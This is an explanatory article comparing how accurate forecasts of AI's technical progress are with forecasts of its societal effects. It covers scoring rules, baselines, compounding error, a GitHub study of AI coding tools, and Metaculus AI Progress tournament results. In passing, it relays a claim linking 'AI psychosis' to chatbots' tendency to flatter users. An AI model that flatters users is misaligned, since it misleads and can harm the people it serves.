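# Are forecasts of AI's technical progress more accurate than forecasts of its effects on society?

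## What counts as technical or societal, and how accuracy is scored

Technical forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern AI systems and the resources that go into them, such as how well the best model will do on a test next year, how many chips the world will have, or what a given ability will cost. Societal forecasts concern people and institutions, such as how many firms will use AI, how it will affect employment, or which laws will pass. Many people assume that technical forecasts are more reliable. Whether past forecasts support this assumption matters because governments plan around societal forecasts, while the best-known predictions about AI are technical, such as when machines will match human workers.

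The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) based its ten-year deficit projections on an economic forecast in which productivity grows faster as generative AI spreads. By 2036, output is forecast to be 1% higher than it would be without AI (Fortune, 2026). In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described economic forecasts about AI as unavoidably joint forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread through the economy. They argued that the best policy depends on both. Slow and uneven adoption may call for little more than retraining programmes, whereas fast, broad automation may call for a new tax system.

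### Technical quantities and societal outcomes

A *technical quantity* is a measure of AI systems or their inputs. A *societal outcome* is a measure of what people and institutions do with AI or because of it. Forecast targets fall roughly on a spectrum from technical to societal.

The range from technical to societal subjects starts with inputs, meaning chips, data centres and the money that companies spend on them. Inputs go into capabilities, which researchers usually measure with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems receive a score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by *task time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Prices are next, meaning what it costs to get a fixed level of performance. Adoption and revenue follow, and they concern customers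 rather than machines. Effects on jobs and output come later, along with laws and public opinion. Questions on Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post forecasts, have covered nearly the whole range. Its listed AI topics included hardware requirements, funding for laboratories, capabilities, adoption, export bans and legislation.

Some quantities are hard to classify. Spending on data centres counts as technical because it buys inputs, though executives decide how much to spend by guessing at future demand. The price of a given capability is also technical. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also covers the rising price of memory chips as data centres bought them up, which is an effect of AI on the economy.

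### Narrow and broad questions

Both technical and societal questions can be narrow or broad, but people often confuse the two distinctions. A single published number or a clearly defined event settles a *narrow question*, while a *broad question* needs judgement or combines many causes.

The 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, asked narrow questions of both kinds. One was about the best score by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Another was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The benchmark score is technical and the revenue is societal, but forecasting them is much the same task, since each has a current figure, some history and a set date for checking the result. A year later, the AI Futures Project's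 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also covered benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion in one questionnaire.

Whether "general" AI has arrived is a broad technical question. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Huang gave no definition or test, and researchers have no generally accepted one. Survey organisers can narrow the question by writing a definition and appointing a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel survey that defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation,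 on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists, so the result still depends on judgement, but the panel's rather than the forecaster's.

The same panel answered a broad societal question about how large AI's effect on human society will be by 2040. Its members, who include experts and *superforecasters* (people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), assigned probabilities to the levels of the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10, but no statistical office publishes a level for AI.

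Even when official statistics are available, AI's effect on them can be a broad question. The economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the effect of the data centre boom and the rise in share prices that came with it. Furman estimated that together they raised output by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage point, but cautioned that these results came from one model and were not definitive. Unemployment itself is a narrow question, but CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that the rate for 2026 will fall between 3.9% and 5.4%, a range five times as wide as Furman's estimate of the AI boom's effect. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI and wrong about unemployment, or the other way round.

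Benchmark forecasts are both more technical and narrower than forecasts of "AI's impact," so if they prove more accurate, either difference could be the reason.

Even narrow questions need careful rules for *resolution*, which is when and how organisers settle a question against what happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, as the AGI Society noted. A forecast of 95% would have been close or far off depending on which software the question's rules specified.

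### What a forecaster states

The simplest numerical forecast is a *median*, the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below. An *interval*, such as CBO's range for unemployment, adds a range and the chance that the result will fall inside it. For an event that either happens or does not, the forecaster states a *probability*. The *forecast horizon* is the time between the forecast and its resolution.

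Forecasts of AGI usually combine these forms. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A Metaculus page from July 2026 showed a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system". The two groups contain different people and answered different questions. Because the questions are broad, it is hard to tell how much of the twenty-year gap is disagreement about the technology.

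Some forecasts are conditional. Karger and colleagues asked economists what growth would be if AI progress turned out slow, moderate or rapid. This separates the economists' views of the technology from their views of its effects, but nobody can score the answers for scenarios that never happen.

### Scoring probabilities

A *Brier score* is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen, each of those four adds 0.04 (0.2 squared) to the total, the fifth adds 0.64 (0.8 squared), and the average is 0.80 ÷ 5 = 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

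A forecaster's score depends partly on the questions. If an event has a 30% chance, as far as anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 30%, and its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Metaculus has noted about its own AI questions that even ideal forecasts score 0.21 or worse when the chances lie between 30% and 70%. An average of 0.20 on one set of questions may therefore be a better performance than 0.10 on another. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise differences in forecasters' ability are mixed up with differences in how predictable the events are. Technical and societal questions are different sets, so their scores are not directly comparable.

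The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a more readable rescaled version, the baseline score, which gives 0 to a uniform guess and 100 to a perfect forecast. On that scale, the same 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not.

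Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. If the score were the probability given to the actual outcome, someone who believed in an 80% chance would expect 0.68 from saying so and 0.80 from claiming certainty. On Metaculus's scale, the same person expects +28 from an honest 80% and only +21 from an inflated 90%. The two rules treat extreme mistakes differently. No single forecast can have a Brier score worse than 1, whereas a log score can be arbitrarily bad. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, so one confident error can ruin the log score of a forecaster whose Brier score looks respectable.

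Brier scoring also works for forecasts of a quantity. Each forecast implies a probability that the result will be below x, for every possible x, and averaging the Brier scores of those probabilities gives the continuous ranked probability score.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen should happen. If CBO publishes many two-thirds ranges, about two-thirds of them should contain the result. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. If three in ten proposed AI laws pass and a forecaster says 30% for every one, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify which laws will pass. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim as the sharpest (most concentrated) forecasts that are still calibrated.

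### Bias, baselines and skill

*Bias* is a tendency to err in one direction. If a forecaster predicts benchmark scores of 50%, 60% and 70% and the results are 60%, 75% and 75%, the errors are −10, −15 and −5 points. The forecaster expected too little progress every time, and the average error, or bias, is −10 points. Another forecaster with errors of −10, −5 and +15 also misses by 10 points on average, but the errors cancel and the bias is zero. The distinction matters because a forecaster can learn to correct a steady bias.

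*Skill* is accuracy compared with a simple baseline on the same question. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score. The five forecasts above have a Brier score of 0.16, and always saying 50% would score 0.25, so their skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The measure comes from meteorology, where the baseline is usually the historical record, such as past July temperatures in Seattle for a forecast of the temperature there on 4 July. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming them becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

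Two baselines are natural for quantities that change over time. The *no-change baseline* is the current value, and the *trend baseline* is the continuation of the recent trend. A forecast can be more accurate than one and less accurate than the other. Say a quantity doubled last year from 100 to 200, a forecaster expects 320 next year, and the result is 380. The forecaster missed by 60. The no-change baseline of 200 missed by 180, so the forecaster's skill against it is 1 − 60 ÷ 180 = 0.67. The trend baseline, another doubling to 400, missed by only 20, so the skill against it is 1 − 60 ÷ 20 = −2.

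### Comparing points, dollars and years

A forecast of a benchmark score misses by percentage points, a forecast of revenue by dollars and a forecast of AGI by years. There is no exchange rate between them. Even errors in the same unit can mislead, as these invented forecasts show:

| Question | Value at the time | Forecast | Result | Raw error | Share of the change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
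| Benchmark score | 20% | 50% | 70% | 20 points too low | 0.62 |
| Combined revenue | $5 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion too low | 0.68 |
| People naming AI as the top national problem | 0.5% | 2% | 0.8% | 1.2 points too high | 3.0 |

The opinion forecast looks far more accurate than the benchmark forecast when scored by raw error, even though the forecaster expected public concern to quadruple and it barely changed.

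The last column is the *share of the change forecast*, which is the change the forecaster expected divided by the change that occurred. A value of 1 is a perfect forecast. A value between 0 and 1 means the forecaster expected too little change, and a value above 1 means they expected too much. A negative value means the change went in the opposite direction from the forecast.

For amounts such as dollars or chips, the share uses logarithms because such quantities tend to grow by multiplication. If a forecaster expects something to double and it quadruples, the forecaster foresaw one doubling out of two, so the share is 0.5. In the revenue row, the share is ln(15 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(25 ÷ 5) = 1.10 ÷ 1.61 = 0.68.

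Percentages need another scale because they cannot pass 100, and a gain of five points means more near the ends than in the middle. The *log-odds* of a percentage is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50% to 67% doubles that ratio, from 1:1 to 2:1, and going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles it, from 9:1 to 19:1. In the benchmark row, the log-odds of 20%, 50% and 70% are −1.39, 0 and 0.85, so the forecaster expected a rise of 1.39 and the actual rise was 2.23, a share of 0.62. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, is not scored as a percentage. A score of 1 stands for the level of human experts and a model can exceed it, so the logarithmic scale for amounts fits better.

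With errors measured on the same scale, a forecast's skill against the no-change baseline is 1 minus the distance of its share from 1. A forecast with a share between 0 and 2 is therefore more accurate than assuming no change. The opinion forecast had a share of 3.0, which gives a skill of about −1, so its error was about twice that of the baseline.

This measure ignores the forecaster's stated uncertainty, and it becomes unstable when the true change is close to zero, because the calculation then divides by almost nothing. It is also sensitive to the starting value. If revenue in the table had really been $7.5 billion when the forecaster wrote, the share would drop from 0.68 to 0.58. The 2025 survey had this problem. Epoch AI noted that its starting revenue figure, $4.7 billion, was already out of date, and that the best FrontierMath score went from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3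 model. Dates have no starting value, so an error in years has to be judged against the forecast horizon. A two-year miss is a much larger error for an event expected in three years than for one expected in thirty.

Raw accuracy misleads most when a figure changes slowly. CBO expects the share of American adults in the labour force to fall by 0.6 point in eleven years, from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036. If someone forecasts 62.2% for next year and the result is 62.4%, the error is 0.2 point, much smaller than the 20-point miss on the benchmark in the table. But repeating the 62.5% figure would have missed by only 0.1 point, so the forecast's skill is −1. The benchmark forecast has a skill of 0.6, measured in plain points against a no-change error of 50.

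Rare events can mislead in the same way. If two bills in a hundred become law and a forecaster says 2% for every bill, the Brier score is about 0.02, eight times better than the 0.16 in the earlier example. The forecaster's skill score is 0.92 against a baseline of 50%, but zero against the historical rate of passage.

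## Reasons for error to grow, or not, from technology to society

People usually expect societal forecasts to be less accurate than technical ones because societal outcomes depend on more steps. AI has to become capable of a task, people have to use it for that task, and the use has to change something, such as output or employment. A forecast of employment can be wrong about two more steps than a forecast of capability.

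In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) described a "long causal chain" between AI capabilities and their impact, and stated that capabilities are more predictable. Their example was a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, imagined the years up to 2026. They judged its predictions about technology eerily accurate, but its predictions about society mostly wrong, even about the direction of change. One forecaster's record is weak evidence for a general rule, but there is also a simple arithmetic reason to expect the pattern.

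### How errors add up

The number of work hours AI will save in a country in 2030 is the product of three quantities: the hours of work AI can help with, the fraction of those hours in which people use it, and the fraction of time it saves them when they do. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a forecast's error in the logarithm of the total is the sum of its errors in the logarithms of the three quantities.

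If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. Take invented standard deviations of 0.3 for capability, 0.5 for adoption given capability, and 0.6 for effect given adoption. The combined standard deviation is

√(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = √0.70 ≈ 0.84.

Raising *e* to these numbers converts them to ordinary factors. A typical forecast of capability is too high or too low by a factor of 1.35, since e^0.3 ≈ 1.35. Adding uncertainty about adoption raises the factor to about 1.8, and adding uncertainty about effect raises it to about 2.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of forecasts miss by more than these factors.

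Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest ones make up most of the total. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still typically be off by a factor of 2.2 on the hours saved. Under these assumptions, even perfect technical forecasts would improve societal ones only a little.

### Why adoption and effects may be harder to forecast

The larger standard deviations for adoption and effect are assumptions, but there are several reasons to think they are realistic. One is that forecasters have less data on how people use AI than on AI itself. METR's trend in task time horizons, which the philosopher Williams (2026) cites in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, goes back to 2019 and gains a data point with each model METR tests. A yearly survey of ChatGPT use would have only about four results by now, because OpenAI released it in November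 2022.

Societal questions also tend to be vaguer than technical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* discussed a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A forecast of 10% "adoption" would be far too low as a share of adults and far too high as a share of working hours. People also disagree about which measure matters. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objected that hours of use are a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

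People can also react to a forecast in ways that change the result. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many observers expected AI to manipulate elections and that this has not happened. The warnings may have led to precautions, or the observers may have been wrong from the start, and the outcome would look the same either way.

Political decisions can come suddenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Where such a ban takes effect, use of AI for legal advice could fall sharply in a single day, whatever the models can do, and past usage figures would not help predict the date.

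Some effects never become forecast questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", a harm they link to chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Forecasting tournaments do not count such surprises as errors because nobody wrote a question about them, so scores on societal questions probably make society look more predictable than it is.

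### Why error may not grow

The calculation assumed that the errors are independent, but they may partly offset each other. If AI improves faster than a forecaster expects, firms have less time to adapt to each level of capability, so adoption at that level is probably lower than forecast. An underestimate of 0.3 for capability and an overestimate of 0.5 for adoption leave a net error of 0.2, or a factor of 1.22, which is smaller than either error.

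The errors would have to offset each other almost as strongly as possible to reverse the result, though. With the standard deviations above and the same correlation between every pair of errors, the forecast of hours saved would be more accurate than the forecast of capability only if that correlation were below −0.48, and the lowest correlation three quantities can share is −0.5. Errors can also reinforce each other, as when an enthusiast expects too much of everything. A correlation of +0.5 would raise the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 3.2.

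A more serious objection is that capability may be much harder to forecast than the calculation assumed. Williams reports that METR's task time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. A forecast that extended the older trend for a year would predict growth by a factor of 3.3, whereas doubling every three and a half months gives a factor of 10.8. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 3.3, which is larger than the typical error for the whole chain from capability to hours saved.

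Benchmark scores also saturate, so errors near 100% look small in percentage points even when they are large in log-odds. Developers can target benchmarks too. The blogger theahura (2026) notes in *AI is not a normal technology* that companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. If a company did this for tasks like those in a benchmark, the score could jump with no sign of it in the earlier trend.

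Large societal totals usually move slowly, because they combine the decisions of millions of people and firms, most of whom do roughly what they did the year before. This makes the totals easy to forecast, but not AI's contribution to them.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to add 0.3% to a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what it produces. With a typical error of a factor of 2.3 either way, the true contribution could be from 0.13% to 0.69%, or $39 billion to $207 billion in a $30 trillion economy. Yet even at the upper end, the forecast of total GDP would be wrong by only 0.39%, and a forecast that ignored AI altogether would be wrong by 0.69%.

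An accurate GDP forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster understood AI's economic effects, because errors from other sources can hide errors about AI. If those other sources give a GDP forecast a typical error of 1 percentage point, an independent typical error of 0.3 points from AI would raise the total only to √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04 points.

### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want researchers to study how testing could become faster, including through computer simulation.

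Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay draws on their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason was safety, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation that might arise. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

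If human organisations set the pace of change, a forecaster who knows when AI will be capable of something knows little about when people will feel the effect. Societal forecasts may still be accurate, because slow change makes timing easier to forecast. Someone who knows that trials take years can confidently predict that a drug discovered today will not reach most patients next year. Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism, however, is mostly about which effects will appear. They call the social impacts of AI in three to five years "anyone's guess", even if capabilities stop improving.

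AI Futures argued that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, determine the speed of adoption. Its reply cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Much of this use bypassed institutions, because a doctor can consult a chatbot without the hospital buying anything. AI Futures also thinks that a few adopters matter far more than the rest, above all AI companies, which are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. They could use AI to build better AI and eventually remove other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

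The figures for doctors and lawyers are good evidence that use can spread quickly, but they don't measure effects. The 76% figure doesn't show how many treatments changed or whether patients did better. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan warned against treating delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, and making faster progress as the same thing. He cited software as a precedent. Many companies have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster.

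According to theahura, the disagreement comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything that people can do, only better. If it will, no human bottleneck remains, and societal forecasts could become almost as accurate as technical ones. But until forecasters know which side is right, the disagreement adds to their uncertainty. For example, if AI will add either 0.3% or 10% to GDP, depending on who is right, even the best compromise forecast, about 1.7%, would be wrong by a factor of almost six in both cases. Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, points out that their strongest arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. A numerical forecast has to get both speed and scale right.

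### How AI's effect on software shrinks between steps

The best measurements of these steps come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier who never adopted it, then compared how their work changed over the next 30 weeks. Using the earlier year made it less likely that the comparison group included undetected AI users.

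Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% when developers used tools that complete code as they type. It rose by 140% when they added interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside them, and by 180% when they also added agents that work alone. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%.

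The effect shrank at almost every stage, as the separate estimates for two kinds of tool show. They refer to weeks 21 to 30 after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
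| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all, so 0.25 implies that extra code adds little without extra human effort.

A forecaster who predicted the 180% rise in coding exactly, and assumed that releases would rise in proportion, would have expected 2.8 times as many releases as before. The actual figure was 1.3 times, so the release forecast would have been too high by a factor of 2.2 despite the correct technical forecast.

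However, the same bottleneck makes forecasts of releases less sensitive to mistakes about coding. With interactive agents, lines of code rose 8.4-fold and releases 1.2-fold, so releases rose only about 9% as much on a logarithmic scale. If that ratio held, someone who was wrong by a factor of two about lines of code would be wrong by only 6% about releases.

This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that errors about capability carry over in full. If only 9% carries over, capability's 0.3 shrinks to about 0.026, and the result depends almost entirely on adoption and effect. If those two have standard deviations of 0.1 each, the combined error would be √(0.026² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, a factor of 1.15, and the societal forecast would be more accurate than the technical one.

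There is some evidence that the bottleneck isn't steady. Demirer and colleagues estimated the rate of shrinkage from autocomplete alone and applied it to interactive agents. The resulting predictions for files, commits and pull requests were too low by roughly two-thirds. They had designed the exercise to show what would happen if agents helped only with writing code, and concluded that agents also help at later stages. The pattern a forecaster would have taken from one generation of tools therefore did not carry over to the next. Firms may also change the pattern. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Demirer advises them to form smaller teams and move resources to the late stages of development.

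Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, they found a moderate overall increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, in which case use should eventually rise. The data were not enough to tell which explanation is right.

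Developers chose whether to adopt AI, so part of the measured effect could come from people adopting new tools just before busy periods. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that commits rose 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for interactive agents. The study does not cover software that companies write for internal use, and AI's effects may shrink by different amounts in fields where it is less advanced.

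### Two predictions to test

If error grows with distance from the technology, forecasts with the same horizon should be most accurate for chips and benchmark scores, less accurate for adoption and revenue, and least accurate for employment. If error instead depends on volatility, horizon and data quality, the subject should make no difference once these are equal. A smoothly growing revenue figure should then be easier to forecast than a benchmark score that jumps.

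The share of the actual change that a forecast predicted is a better measure for this test than raw error, which makes forecasts of slow-moving totals like GDP look too good. The forecasts compared also have to look equally far ahead, since errors in technology forecasts grow with time. The most informative comparisons are between steady societal series and erratic technical ones, where the two predictions differ. Poor forecasts of AI's effect on employment would fit both predictions, because that effect is far from the technology and also hard to measure.

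## Two early tournaments that asked about both kinds

The best test of whether technical questions are easier to forecast than societal ones would have the same people answer both kinds at the same time and under the same rules, so that differences in forecasters' skill or effort could not explain the result. Two tournaments came close to this. Metaculus ran one on AI progress, with questions that closed in 2020 and 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other in 2022, on threats to humanity, including AI.

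### The AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and the tournament that followed offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted them into four categories:

- Thirty-two asked for the best score on a benchmark at a given date. The benchmarks included ImageNet (labelling photographs), COCO (finding objects in them) and SQuAD 2.0 (answering questions about a passage).
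- Ten concerned compute, the field's word for computing power. They covered the performance of graphics chips (GPUs) per dollar, the size of the largest AI training run, and the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.
- Seventeen asked how many papers on a branch of machine learning would appear on a preprint server in a given period.
- Ten were economic indicators, such as Alphabet's market value and the share of software and information services in US GDP.

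Benchmarks and compute are technical quantities, and the economic indicators are societal outcomes. Paper counts are harder to classify because they measure what researchers choose to work on.

Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records, as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts. The prediction is a probability distribution, so Prieto could find the percentile at which each result fell. A result at the 90th percentile is one that forecasters gave only a 10% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's results should spread evenly between 0 and 100 and average 50. For tests where a lower number is better, Prieto reversed the percentiles so that a high one always meant faster progress than forecasters expected.

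Across all 69 questions there was no sign of bias, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain. Prieto published the result of every question, and grouping them by category gives these figures:

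| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the result | Median miss, as % of the result | Mean log score | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 1.5% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 18% | −0.60 | 0.87 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 2% | 1.21 | 1.70 |

Prieto noted that the percentiles could mean AI is improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it gets and its effects in the world lag behind, but gave reasons to doubt this. Six of the ten compute questions were about the TOP500 list, but most of those supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

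The errors in the worst compute forecasts also had little to do with AI. The median forecast for January 2022 was that the best GPU would deliver 69 points of graphics performance per dollar, but the actual figure was 23. Prieto blamed a spike in GPU prices, caused by broken supply chains after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

Forecasters also overestimated the size of the largest training run as of February 2023 by 81%. But the official result probably left out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 but had trained in 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate.

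### Accuracy by category

Prieto tested each category for bias but reported accuracy only for the tournament as a whole, so the table's accuracy figures are new information about which kind of question was harder.

Benchmark forecasts had the smallest typical miss of the four categories but the worst median log score. The best score on an established benchmark may change by only a few points in a year. Forecasters knew this and gave very narrow ranges. On the COCO question for June 2021, they put half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6, and the result was 58.7. The error was only 2%, but the log score was −2.61, where a uniform guess scores 0.

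The forecasters had expected almost no change from the current record, so the share of the change they forecast was close to zero. A new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed. Prieto described a similar case on a benchmark for labelling every part of an image. As months passed without new results, forecasters came to predict that the current record would stand. It then improved, which was unsurprising given the trend over several years. On that question, extending the trend would probably have beaten the crowd's forecast.

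The benchmarks' mean score of 0.79 also overstates the accuracy of those forecasts. It depends on four questions with scores above 5, and the other 28 average 0.04, about the same as a uniform guess. Two of the four were about the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and on both the result was the lowest value the question allowed. For the later date, the median forecast was almost 1.5 million points and the result was 43,791. The forecast still scored 5.34 because some of its probability was concentrated at the bottom of the range.

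Economic indicators had the best scores, and most of them hardly moved. Forecasters expected software and information services to make up 3.04% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2021, and the actual figure was 3.09%. The two large misses were on stock market values for February 2023, after the slump of 2022. Forecasters expected a fund of technology shares to trade at 461, but it traded at 281. They expected Alphabet to be worth $1.84 trillion, but it was worth $1.05 trillion. Alphabet was worth about $1.46 trillion when the question closed, so the share of the change forecast was about −0.7.

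Only one of the ten economic questions was about work. Forecasters predicted how much the average degree of automation in key US professions would change by January 2022. The median forecast was 1.75 and the result was 1.31, and this question had the best log score of the ten. But the middle half of the forecast ran from −0.45 to 4.46, so forecasters were unsure even whether automation would rise. The good record on economic indicators therefore comes mostly from forecasts of slow-moving national and financial totals, and is weak evidence of how accurately people forecast AI's effects.

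These differences between categories are also uncertain. The 69 questions come from only about 30 series, because the organisers asked about most quantities at two or three dates, and errors on the same series tend to repeat. The mean log score was 0.42 higher for economic indicators than for benchmarks, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.6 even if every question counts as independent. Scores also depend on how wide a range each question allowed, since a uniform guess is easier to beat when the range includes many implausible values. Removing the two questions about GPU prices raises the mean score for compute from −0.60 to 0.97.

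Still, these results don't suggest that technical questions are easier, since forecasters did worse on benchmarks and compute than on economic indicators. Volatility and horizon seem to matter more than subject. Forecasters did well on the GDP shares and badly on GPU prices and long-range share prices.

### Horizon and the rest of Metaculus

Prieto found no relationship between log score and horizon, measured from a question's close to its resolution, across horizons of about four months to two years. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.002 per day, or about ±0.7 per year. The mean log score for the whole tournament was only 0.701, so the data do not rule out that a one-year increase in horizon would eliminate the forecasters' entire advantage over a uniform guess.

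Paper counts give a cleaner comparison across time horizons, because the organisers asked about nearly the same fields each time. Forecasts missed by an average of 5% when questions closed four months before resolution, 11% when they closed ten months before, and 18% when they closed about two years before. The mean log score fell from 1.22 to 0.98 to 0.76 over the same horizons. Forecasters had expected exponential growth to continue, as Prieto noted about papers on natural language processing, but growth was weaker than in earlier years. An error in a growth rate adds up over time, so longer forecasts missed by more.

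The tournament's mean log score was 0.701, far below the 2.17 that Metaculus averaged on all its resolved questions about quantities. Prieto mentioned base 2 when a reader asked how to interpret the scores. In that base, a score of 0.701 means that the forecast typically gave the result about 1.6 times as much probability as a uniform guess would, and 2.17 means 4.5 times as much. Prieto suggested that the AI questions might be harder, or that they might have attracted less effort or weaker forecasters despite the prizes. The number of forecasters on a question, which ranged from about 25 to 100, made no difference to the score.

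Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected that this comparison was unfair. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before resolution (32 of the 69, in Prieto's data), while most other questions on the platform stay open until much nearer the result, when forecasters know more. Mühlbacher expected scores averaged over each question's whole life to differ in size but show a similar pattern. Prieto agreed that the caveat was important if Metaculus questions usually close well under a year before they resolve.

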